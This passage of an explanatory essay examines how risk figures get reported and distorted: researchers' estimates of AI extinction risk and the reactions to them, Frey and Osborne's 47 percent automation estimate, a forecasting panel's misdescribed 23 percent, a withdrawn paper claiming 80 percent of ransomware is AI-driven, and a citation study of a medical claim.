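Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Nolan reported that Marks was posting in a personal capacity. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

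Later that month, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei if he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), writes that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares is a harsh critic of the company, so his account may not be the most generous one. If he quotes Amodei fairly, Amodei may have lowered his estimate since 2025, or he may think 25 percent is not all that high, but we can't tell which without a number.

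### Reactions in legislatures and among the public

Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Neither senator's quoted words include a percentage, and Sanders stressed who had given the warning.

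Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already joined forces on a ban the week before, according to Common Dreams, so the bill was not a response to Hubinger. Sanders also arranged a briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher.

Lichtenberg doubts that the argument explains the size of the reaction, because other researchers had said much the same when they resigned. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days. Between the two posts, Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies build, which may have made them more willing to listen. Lichtenberg also points out that how many people see a claim is no evidence that it is true.

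Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it "moderate". Without answers to the same question from early September, nobody can say how much Coxon and Hubinger influenced these answers. The answers are also hard to compare with Hubinger's estimate, since someone who agrees with his 10 percent could reasonably call that risk either moderate or significant.

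### Should experts give a number at all?

Hinton himself gave a reason to doubt such estimates when he told CNN, according to Axios, that anybody who makes them "is really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, also thinks any number is a wild guess, but he still explains his view by comparing probabilities. He considers doom from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

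Describing a risk only in words has a drawback too, because "could" fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. Hubinger's percentage at least lets people see how far he is from LeCun and ask him what would change his estimate.

They may still misunderstand him. Axios noted that inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside the company hear it as they would hear a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

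Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky raise a different objection in a footnote on the *If Anyone Builds It* site. They argue that a single probability combines how dangerous the technology is with how people will respond to the danger. Suppose an expert thinks disaster has an 80 percent chance if companies carry on as they are and a 5 percent chance if governments stop them, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. The expert's p(doom) is then 42.5 percent, which doesn't show how much depends on the governments. Soares and Yudkowsky worry that people who hear only the total will conclude that nothing can be done, and so help to bring the disaster about. They still publish the experts' numbers, and ask readers to treat them as reports of an emergency without assuming that they are accurate.

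This is a strong objection to giving a single number, but it is also a reason to give two, because a legislator deciding whether to support a ban needs the 80% and the 5% more than their average of 42.5%.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the talk is harmful. He called the Anthropic researchers' statements "deranged", and his headline presented their warning as a threat. His more useful point is that "AI" is too broad a term. He thinks the immediate danger comes from programs that use language models to act for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and that companies could simply stop building them. Regulators can't use a probability that "AI" kills everyone to decide which systems to restrict.

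On the other side, Amodei has said that being frank about the dangers is key to a good outcome, though he dislikes the term p(doom). Coxon wrote in his post that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That is good evidence of his sincerity, but not of Hubinger's, since Hubinger stayed. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

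Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the warnings by pointing to people with no company to promote. Writing in October 2026, he cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which over half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Like many who quoted the earlier rounds, he doesn't say in that sentence which survey question the figure comes from. His evidence makes it hard to dismiss Hubinger's concern as a sales pitch, but sincere people can still be wrong about the number.

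Experts can also say how uncertain their estimates are. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the first year after AI reaches roughly human level, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

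## The claim that 47 percent of jobs are at risk from automation

Expert judgement is harder to recognise once a statistical model has processed it than when one person, such as Hinton or Legg, gives a probability. In September 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. They based the estimate on yes-or-no judgements about 70 occupations. Other researchers published a much lower estimate within three years, and Frey and Osborne published a clarification within five, so there has been time to see what effect both had.

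### From 70 labels to a percentage

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label each of the 70 occupations 1 if "state of the art" computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it couldn't. Accountants, taxi drivers and technical writers all got a 1. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about, and drew on discussions at a workshop in Oxford's engineering department. The labels didn't include a probability or a date.

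Next, Frey and Osborne described every occupation with nine ratings from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database based partly on surveys of workers. The ratings measure how much a job needs abilities that machines lacked, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the ratings and labels of the original 70 occupations to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. These included the original 70, because Frey and Osborne accepted that some labels might be wrong. Waiters, for example, were labelled 0, but the classifier scored them at 0.94.

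Finally, Frey and Osborne classified occupations above 0.7 as "high risk" and calculated that they accounted for 47 percent of US employment. Another 19 percent of workers were in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent in low-risk ones, below 0.3.

To check the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not, it ranked the automatable one higher about nine times in ten. This is good evidence that the labels follow a pattern, but not that they are correct. If the researchers had consistently overestimated what computers can do, the classifier's predictions would have had the same bias.

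### How a score becomes a number of jobs

Heavy truck drivers scored 0.79, which is above the 0.7 cutoff, so the method counts all of them as at risk rather than 79 percent. Light truck drivers scored 0.69, so it counts none of them as at risk.

The table shows what this does to five driving occupations. The labels and scores come from Frey and Osborne. The job numbers are from May 2015 and appear in the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The last column gives the Council of Economic Advisers' estimate from the same report, which takes into account what each kind of driver does besides driving.

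| Occupation | Label | Score | Jobs | Counted with the 0.7 cut-off | Advisers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | None | 0.79 | 1,678,280 | All | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light truck drivers | 1 | 0.69 | 826,510 | None | 165,300–495,910 |
| School bus drivers | None | 0.89 | 505,560 | All | 151,670–202,220 |
| Taxi drivers | 1 | 0.89 | 180,960 | All | 108,580–180,960 |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 1 | 0.67 | 168,620 | None | 101,170–168,620 |

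The researchers had judged the jobs of light truck drivers and city bus drivers to be fully automatable, yet the 47 percent includes neither group. It does include school bus drivers, although the advisers thought most of those jobs would survive because somebody has to look after the children.

Some of these differences cancel out. The cut-off gives a total of about 2.4 million jobs for the five occupations, and the advisers' ranges add up to between 1.9 and 2.7 million. The overall percentage may therefore be more reliable than the score for any one job, unless most of the errors are in the same direction.

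### What Frey and Osborne said about timing

In "The Future of Employment", Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Their 47 percent figure covers what is technically possible and leaves out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

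Other sentences in the same paper sound more like forecasts. In the introduction, Frey and Osborne say they will argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". Later they write that high-probability occupations are likely to be replaced "relatively soon". Readers who took the 47 percent as a prediction of job losses ignored an explicit warning, but Frey and Osborne's wording gave them some reason to read it that way.

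### Fifteen million British jobs

Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, applied the method to Britain in *Labour's share*, a speech to trade unionists on 12 November 2015. He said that up to 15 million UK jobs could be at risk of automation (Haldane, 2015).

The Bank's staff got this number by multiplying each occupation's probability by the number of people in it and adding up the results, rather than by using a cut-off. By that method, the heavy truck drivers in the table would count as about 1.3 million jobs, and the light truck drivers as 570,000 instead of none.

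The choice of method made a large difference. The speech's figure of 15 million jobs is nearly half of the total, since its unemployment figures imply that about 32 million people were in work. But Haldane also reported that only about a third of UK jobs were in the high-risk group, which would be roughly 11 million. The think tank Autonomy attributes a similar share, 35.4 percent, to Frey and Osborne. It is a coincidence that the British 15 million and the American 47 percent are both nearly half of all jobs.

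Haldane called the estimate "broad brush" and warned that such projections might be "far too pessimistic". The Bank of England's press notice, *Labour's Share* (2015), mentioned only "many millions" of jobs, but reporters still used the 15 million figure. Chu (2015), in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*, wrote in the Independent the same day that "some fifteen million" jobs were at risk, omitting the "up to". Central Banking's *Haldane charts impact of automation on UK economy* kept the upper limit but changed jobs at risk to people "replaced by robots".

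Haldane also recommended a tool on the BBC's website that gave the risk for individual jobs. He said accountants had a 95 percent probability of "vocational extinction". Frey and Osborne had helped to build the tool, which drew 1.3 million views on its first day, according to the University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*. Accountants who looked themselves up could not have known that their profession was one of the 70, and that the researchers had labelled it automatable before the classifier ran.

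### How other researchers got 9 and 14 percent

In the June 2016 working paper *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated that 9 percent of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria. They scored individual workers' jobs instead of whole occupations, using a survey that asked people what they do at work. Frey and Osborne give the same score to an office clerk who enters data all day and one who mostly calms angry customers, but Arntz and colleagues can score them differently.

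In a study for the OECD two years later, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used data on individual workers from 32 countries and found that 14 percent of jobs were highly automatable. Osborne and Frey responded to both studies in *Automation and the future of work* (April 2018).

Osborne and Frey objected that Arntz and colleagues had included workers' sex, education and income in the model, so that it rated a female taxi driver with a doctorate as safer from self-driving cars than a man with decades of experience. The objection is good, because a self-driving taxi can replace either driver, but it can't explain most of the gap between the estimates. They acknowledged that the OECD study left such characteristics out, and its estimate was still less than a third of theirs.

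Frey and Osborne's main reply to the OECD was that tasks can't vary enough among truck drivers to bring the estimate down from 47 percent to 14, and that employers would simplify jobs to suit the machines anyway. They asked the OECD to publish the spread of scores within each occupation. Frey was still waiting for an answer to that request when he spoke to the New Statesman.

The cut-off probably explains much of the disagreement. All three studies start from the same 70 labels, and their headline figures include only jobs that score above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne's classifier put most occupations near the top or bottom of the scale, while the OECD's scores were more often in the middle, below the cut-off. Osborne and Frey report that a further 32 percent of jobs in the OECD study scored between 50 and 70 percent. The OECD could therefore have announced that 46 percent of jobs were more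 likely than not to be automatable.

Comparing the medians also narrows the gap. The median job in the OECD study had a 48 percent probability of automation. In the 2013 study it was in the medium group, below 70 percent. These results still differ, but they aren't contradictory.

In *Behind the headline number* (2019), University of Melbourne economists Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland identified the subjective decision to call whole occupations fully automatable as a major weakness of the 47 percent estimate. The rival estimates all share this problem because they depend on the same decisions. Coelli and Borland also found that the scores explained changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018 no better than older measures of how routine a job is. This is evidence against using the scores as a forecast, but weaker evidence against a claim about what is technically possible. Five years is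 also a short test for automation that might take twenty.

### The White House prints both numbers

In their December 2016 report, White House officials used both available estimates and gave the share of jobs under threat in the next ten to twenty years as "from 9 to 47 percent". For comparison, they added that shrinking or closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more.

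The range was fairer than either number alone, but it could mislead readers into assuming that the true figure lay between its ends. Both ends came from the same labels, processed in two ways, so if the labels were badly wrong, the ends could be both too high or both too low.

The report also misdescribed the method. The experts had given yes-or-no answers about the best equipment of the day, but the report stated that they had classified occupations by how likely "foreseeable" AI was to replace them over roughly the next decade or two. This error made the 47 percent sound like the result of a survey of forecasts.

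In another passage, the officials wrote that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation. Their chart of the same result has a title about the share of jobs, but its axis is labeled "Median Probability of Automation", which is a different statistic. If every low-paid job had a score of 0.83, the median would be 83 percent, but the share of jobs above the cut-off would be 100 percent.

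The range didn't survive for long in other people's accounts:

- The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a web post introducing the report, gave neither number and stated that specific predictions were not possible.
- Two days later, the Oxford Martin School (2016), where Frey and Osborne ran a research programme, announced that the report had cited their work. It gave only the 47 percent, with a deadline of "the next two decades".
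- TechRadar's *Almost half of all US jobs could be taken over* mentioned that the report cited two studies, but put the higher number in the headline. It also misspelt Osborne's name as "Osbourne", as the report had, which suggests that the White House was its relay for the study.
- In January 2017 the computing site TOP500 gave both numbers and explained that automation affects tasks more than whole occupations.

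The study had also reached other governments and international organisations. The University of Oxford lists its use in a review of working practices commissioned by the British prime minister, a study for Germany's labour ministry, and reports by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Osborne gave evidence to a House of Commons committee in 2016. The university compiled its list to show its research's influence, so the list is a good record of who used the study but probably leaves out those who rejected it.

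### "Wasn't even a prediction"

In their April 2018 article, Osborne and Frey complained that people had often taken their estimate to imply "an employment apocalypse". They wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it "said nothing about the pace" of automation. They compared it to estimating in 1900 which jobs machines could do, when more than 40 percent of the workforce was in farming. Most of those farming jobs later disappeared, but the estimate would not have shown when, or what people would do instead.

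Frey and Osborne were right that they had never forecast unemployment. Their statement about pace is harder to accept, since they had twice written "perhaps a decade or two" and had called the probability scale "a rough timeline".

They also defended the classifier's result for waiters, writing that it "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. One chain shows only that some restaurants can do without waiters. The University of Oxford later made the weaker claim that tablet ordering in US restaurants had "somewhat borne out" the result.

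Even the people closest to the study kept calling its 47 percent figure a prediction after the clarification. Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". In June 2019, fourteen months after the clarification, the Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019) described the figure as "a startling prediction about the future of work". In 2023, the school's summary of new work by Frey and Osborne opened with what they had "predicted" ten years earlier.

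### The reappraisal for generative AI

*Generative AI and the Future of Work* reconsidered Frey and Osborne's study after the arrival of systems such as GPT-4, which can write text and hold conversations. According to the Oxford Martin School, the two now thought that computers could automate more work than before, especially remote tasks, but still expected in-person relationships to protect many jobs. The school's summary gives no new percentage.

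By 2023, Frey and Osborne had changed their minds about some occupations. Truck driving had been one of their main examples in 2013 of work that computers would soon take over, but they now thought generative AI was unlikely to do much driving because the consequences of mistakes on the road are too serious. Creative work had looked safe in 2013 because they had included originality in their classifier as an obstacle to automation. They now expected creative professionals to face more competition and lower pay, though Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was better at "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

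In an article for the University of Oxford, Frey and Osborne wrote that many jobs would be automated, but "not because of the latest wave of Generative AI". They were judging the systems of 2023. Quoting the 47 percent as an estimate of what chatbots will do to employment would be a mistake, since they calculated it before such systems existed and for a different mix of technologies.

### Did the rival numbers replace the 47 percent?

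Specialists quickly noticed the 9 percent estimate. Sachs, of Harvard Law School, contrasted it with the "now-famous" 47 percent that had dominated recent debate. In November 2016, the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) presented the lower estimate to general readers, with the answer "Well, probably not" in its title. When the OECD published its 14 percent estimate, MIT Technology Review's *Only 14 percent of the world has to worry about robots* (2018) compared all three.

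These articles gave readers a reason to doubt the 47 percent figure, but two of the three also introduced it to readers who hadn't heard of it. A lower estimate is news only in comparison with a higher one, so writers who reported 9 or 14 percent had good reason to repeat the figure those estimates were meant to correct.

The lower estimates were also at a practical disadvantage because there were two of them and people confused their origins. Osborne and Frey attributed the 9 percent estimate to the University of Mannheim, while MIT Technology Review and the White House attributed it to the OECD, which later produced the 14 percent estimate. A reader could easily conclude that the OECD had raised its estimate by half in two years, but the two figures came from different researchers using different models.

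Peer review had no visible effect on the number. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* received Frey and Osborne's paper in September 2015 and put it online in September 2016, three months after Arntz and colleagues published their estimate. The University of Oxford describes the changes from the 2013 version as minor. By August 2020 the journal version had 7,625 citations. These include citations by critics as well as supporters, and nobody has sorted them, so the total shows that the study remained important but not that people still believed the result.

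Some later accounts explained the claim well but also changed it. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, wrote that the study had predicted 47 percent of jobs "could be lost". It then told policymakers that it was important to understand the study's method, starting with the hand-made labels.

The most recent example is *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an online encyclopedia biography from 2025 or later, which introduces Frey as the co-author of the paper that estimated 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. This description is accurate and includes the country, the date and the word "estimated". But biographies usually mention their subject's best-known result, so this one doesn't show whether politicians or journalists still rely on the number.

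## Two figures challenged soon after publication: a forecasting panel's 23 percent and a ransomware paper's 80 percent

Frey and Osborne clarified what their 47 percent meant almost five years after they published it. In 2025, critics challenged two other figures much sooner after publication. One was a forecast about AI progress, which its publishers reworded, and the other was a share of criminal attacks, which its publishers took down.

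### A forecast about colleagues

On 10 November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for predictions about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in the first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, that most of these forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

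One number they used to support this was 23 percent. According to the original text, the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own.

The experts had answered a different question, and their 23 percent was a prediction of how fellow panelists would vote. Yarrow Bouchard quotes the question in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025): "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match?

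Suppose the panel has 100 members, and two of them make their predictions as follows:

- Anna thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance. If it happens, she expects 95 colleagues to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15 to choose it, because people will disagree about what counts. Her average is 0.10 × 95 + 0.90 × 15 = 23.
- Ben thinks rapid progress has a 40 percent chance. He expects 50 colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5 if it doesn't. His average is 0.40 × 50 + 0.60 × 5 = 23.

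Anna and Ben both answer 23 percent, although Ben thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Anna does. A third member could be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still give the same answer, because they expect 23 colleagues to judge wrongly. A member's predicted vote equals their own probability of rapid progress only if they expect every colleague to judge correctly, or expect the mistakes in each direction to cancel out.

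The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. The institute penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average, 23. If it penalised the size of the error instead, Anna's best answer would be 15 and Ben's 5, because those are the votes they consider most likely. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

The words "best match" cause a separate problem, because a vote for a scenario doesn't mean that everything in it has happened. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expects less than that still has to choose "slow", and someone who expects most of the rapid scenario, but no cancer cures, may choose "rapid".

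### How the institute changed its wording

Bouchard raised the "best match" problem first, and the institute quickly agreed to fix it. On 14 November, four days after the launch, Bouchard added the exact survey question to the post. After trying several times to explain why the answers weren't probabilities, Bouchard turned to a blogger who writes as titotal, thinking titotal's reputation and knowledge of mathematics would be more persuasive.

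Titotal found three versions of the question in the white paper. The survey asked for a share of panellists, a footnote described the probability that panellists would choose a scenario, and the main text reported the probability of the scenario itself. After an exchange with titotal, the institute corrected all three references in the paper and its forum announcement. In the corrected wording, the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to pick the rapid scenario as the one closest to reality.

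On 21 November Bouchard was still describing the mistake as possible, and by December Wladawsky-Berger (2025) was quoting the corrected sentence on his blog. The correction therefore seems to have come between eleven days and seven weeks after the launch.

The institute defended the question. It wants to find out which experts forecast well, and nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" until people agree on who decides whether it happened. The panel also forecast that AI will use 7 percent of US electricity in 2030, which is much easier to check. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of colleagues' votes.

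Titotal agreed that questions need to be scorable, but replied that one answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If Bob predicts that half the panel will say "rapid", he may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or he may think the panel chooses at random. Titotal suggested asking experts for their own probability as well. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reported on a survey round that asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. That question is closer to what readers had thought the 23 percent meant.

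Karger also objected that the mistake hardly affected the paper, which had five main findings, each with several kinds of evidence. That is a fair defence of the paper, since the mistake concerned one of 18 questions, but it does less to support the 23 percent figure when people quote it without the other evidence.

The new sentence describes the question correctly, but it remains unclear which question respondents thought they were answering. The scenarios took three and a half pages to describe, and at least one experienced forecaster who took part admitted misreading the question. The 23 percent is probably an average of predicted votes and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

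The old reading still appears elsewhere, too. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that experts put "23% odds" on rapid progress. The article may have copied the institute's wording before the correction. An automatic summary below the institute's corrected forum announcement still gives very rapid progress "only a 23% chance".

### Eight gangs and 2,811 attacks

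In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security published a working paper on ransomware, which criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data and then demand payment. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83 percent of recorded ransomware attacks in 2024, or 2,272 out of 2,811, to "threat actors utilizing AI". Its subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven".

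The paper doesn't describe any examination of the 2,811 attacks for signs of AI, but its tables show where the total came from. Siegel and colleagues listed eight gangs as users of AI, and the 2,272 is the sum of every attack by those gangs in 2024. The 2,811 is the same sum plus the attacks by two more gangs, Play and Medusa. Adding up the paper's counts for each gang gives these totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
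|---|---|---|
| Eight gangs counted as AI users | 2,262 | 2,272 |
| Play and Medusa | 489 | 539 |
| All ten | 2,751 | 2,811 |
| Share of the eight | 82.2% | 80.8% |

The 80 percent is a share of ten gangs' attacks, because the total leaves out every other ransomware gang. Elsewhere the paper states that the top ten AI-using gangs account for almost 80 percent of all ransomware attacks. If these are the same ten, the eight gangs' share of all attacks would be about 65 percent, even if the paper was right about who used AI. The ten also come from a table of "AI Associated" gangs, so the result would have been 100 percent if the researchers had applied that label consistently.

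Siegel and colleagues described a "surge in AI-driven ransomware attacks". By their own method, the share fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, and the number of attacks by the eight gangs rose by only ten. The method couldn't have detected a surge, because it counts all of a gang's attacks the same way, whether they happened before or after the gang began using AI.

The evidence that the gangs used AI varied in strength and was best for FunkSec. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* accepts that FunkSec had probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. FunkSec accounted for 74 of the attacks, under 3 percent. For Akira, which accounted for 314, Siegel and colleagues cited a web page whose title described the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". They used a prediction about 2025 as evidence about 2024, which is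 close to what Greenberg called invention.

The paper also counted attacks by gangs that use AI, but its executive summary described them as attacks that AI "drives". If a gang used a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom notes but broke into networks with stolen passwords, all its attacks would count as "AI-driven". As more people use AI for everyday tasks, this method will push the figure towards 100 percent, whether or not AI makes the attacks any worse.

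### The objections

Newspapers and trade sites took up the figure five months after the paper's date. MIT Sloan had published an article about it, originally titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to extracts from The Register in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. That article was probably the relay for some of the coverage:

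- On 11 September 2025 Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks, and called the statistic "comprehensive, real-world data".
- The same day came Dataconomy's *MIT Sloan 80% of ransomware attacks use AI* (2025), with a remark by Siegel that also appears, in a longer form, in MIT Sloan's article.
- Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, linked to the paper itself.
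- Mugglehead turned the figure into "eight out of 10".
- TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* turned it round, and so implied that someone had checked the other 20 percent and found no AI.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who responds to ransomware attacks for a living, called the paper "almost complete nonsense". According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, he wrote that the paper claimed without evidence that nearly every major gang used AI, and that this was untrue of many gangs he monitored. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that the companies called in after attacks still find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and devices nobody had updated.

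Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, objected that the paper counted gangs "known to use AI for anything in any capacity" and never explained how its authors knew. He had tracked many of the gangs and said they didn't use AI. He added that several had stopped operating before 2023, one before the first GPT model.

Hutchins's point about the dates damages the paper's credibility more than it damages the arithmetic. The paper does present old malware as examples of AI at work, including WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017. But the 2,272 attacks it counts don't include these, and its table lists attacks in both 2023 and 2024 for all eight gangs it does include. The more serious objection to the 80 percent figure is that nobody had measured AI use in the attacks.

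Beaumont and Hutchins may have understated how much particular gangs use AI. *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, reports that leaked chats from BlackBasta, one of the eight, show members discussing using ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug their tools. The commentary finds that AI has made some steps of ransomware operations more productive, but finds little evidence that it has changed how the gangs operate. These findings are compatible with widespread criminal use of AI, but they don't support the label "AI-driven".

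### What replaced the 80 percent

By November 2025 MIT Sloan had removed the paper and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". TechRadar quoted Siegel as saying the main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it" and that companies could prepare. The paper had already given a measurement to two decimal places, which is hard to reconcile with the second point.

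MIT Sloan also gave its article a more neutral title, as Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* noted. The current version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer contains the 80 percent figure. MIT Sloan says in an editor's note that it removed references to a working paper, but the note doesn't name the paper, give the figure or mention that anyone disputed it.

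Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research centre behind the paper, had linked to it in *Newsletter #59* (2025). *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the quarter of the withdrawal, doesn't mention it. In January 2026 the centre and two partners won a €700,000 grant for a project that will try to tell AI-driven threats from conventional ones, according to *Newsletter #62* (2026). Siegel and Zeijlemaker took part in the launch. The project could supply the measurement that the paper lacked, but the promised update of the paper doesn't seem to have appeared.

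Sivesind's article still included the 80 percent figure in July 2026, after the paper's withdrawal. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the figure to reject it, and wrote that the criticism had forced MIT to withdraw the paper "temporarily", which suggests that MIT later reinstated it. Advania's *The rise of AI in cyber threats* also reports the figure and the criticism.

In October 2026, CBS News published a similar number in the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The earlier 80 percent never measured AI use, so the two figures don't show a rise of four points, though someone who remembers the first could easily read them that way. "Linked to" is also loose enough to cover a gang that uses AI only for its emails.

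### Who could correct the figures, and where

The institute changed its wording within weeks of publication. MIT Sloan withdrew the ransomware paper about seven months after the date on it, but only about two months after the first news articles. The delay may have been mostly because few people read working papers in a research centre's newsletter, and the September headlines brought this one to people who were familiar with the gangs.

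Bouchard could find the institute's mistake without special knowledge because the survey question was in the same document as the sentence that misreported it. Bouchard still thought it necessary to recruit someone with a better reputation. Beaumont and Hutchins had a reputation and first-hand knowledge, and they criticised the ransomware paper in public, where other journalists could quote them. Simple arithmetic was enough to find the problem with the ten gangs, but neither man mentions it in the remarks that others quoted.

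The institute also had the easier correction to make, because it could rewrite a few sentences and keep its main conclusions, whereas Siegel and colleagues had put the disputed number in their subtitle. The institute replaced the old wording in the paper itself, so anyone who consults it now will read the corrected version. People who go back to MIT Sloan's website will see its notes, but those who saw the figure only in the press will not.

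Efosa Udinmwen wrote both the TechRadar article that spread the 80 percent figure and the one that reported its withdrawal. Pixel Envy pointed out that the second article didn't mention the first, and that TechRadar hadn't added a link in the first article to warn its readers.

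## Two measured cases from medicine: the amyloid claim and the opioid letter

Nobody has a complete list of the articles, web pages and speeches that repeat an AI risk figure, so the retellings described so far are only examples. Medical papers are easier to collect because indexes list them. Greenberg, the neurologist who studied how citation can distort a claim, gathered every English-language paper in one large index that stated the amyloid claim, which is about a muscle disease. A group in Toronto later counted the papers that cited a five-sentence letter about addiction to painkillers. The amyloid claim contains no number, but Greenberg's map of its citations is more detailed than the Toronto count. The letter is more like the AI survey because it contained a risk figure with a condition attached, which most people who cited it left out.

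### How Greenberg built the map

The claim is that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscle. Greenberg chose it because it matters to patients. It had guided research and treatment trials, and at least 200 journal articles had presented it as likely or established.

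He first searched PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers, for English-language papers that might mention beta amyloid or two related molecules in connection with muscle disease. He found 766 papers. Of these, 302 discussed amyloid in inclusion body myositis, and 242 of those discussed the specific molecules.

Greenberg copied out every statement about the claim from the 242 papers, along with the references given for it. He sorted the 675 citations by what the citing authors had written: 636 supported the claim, 21 criticised it and 18 were neutral. He drew a citation network from these. Sorting statements takes judgement, so a colleague checked the text and citations from 17 percent of the papers.

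By October 2007 the map contained 220,553 citation paths, or chains of references, that supported the claim and 28 that criticised it.

### Ten papers with data

Greenberg compared just ten papers that reported experiments on patients' muscle. The four that supported the claim all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four reported how many muscle fibres were affected.

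The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers came from the laboratory that produced the four supportive ones. Its researchers had found related molecules in regenerating muscle in every other muscle disease they looked at, so the molecules may be a general sign of muscle repair.

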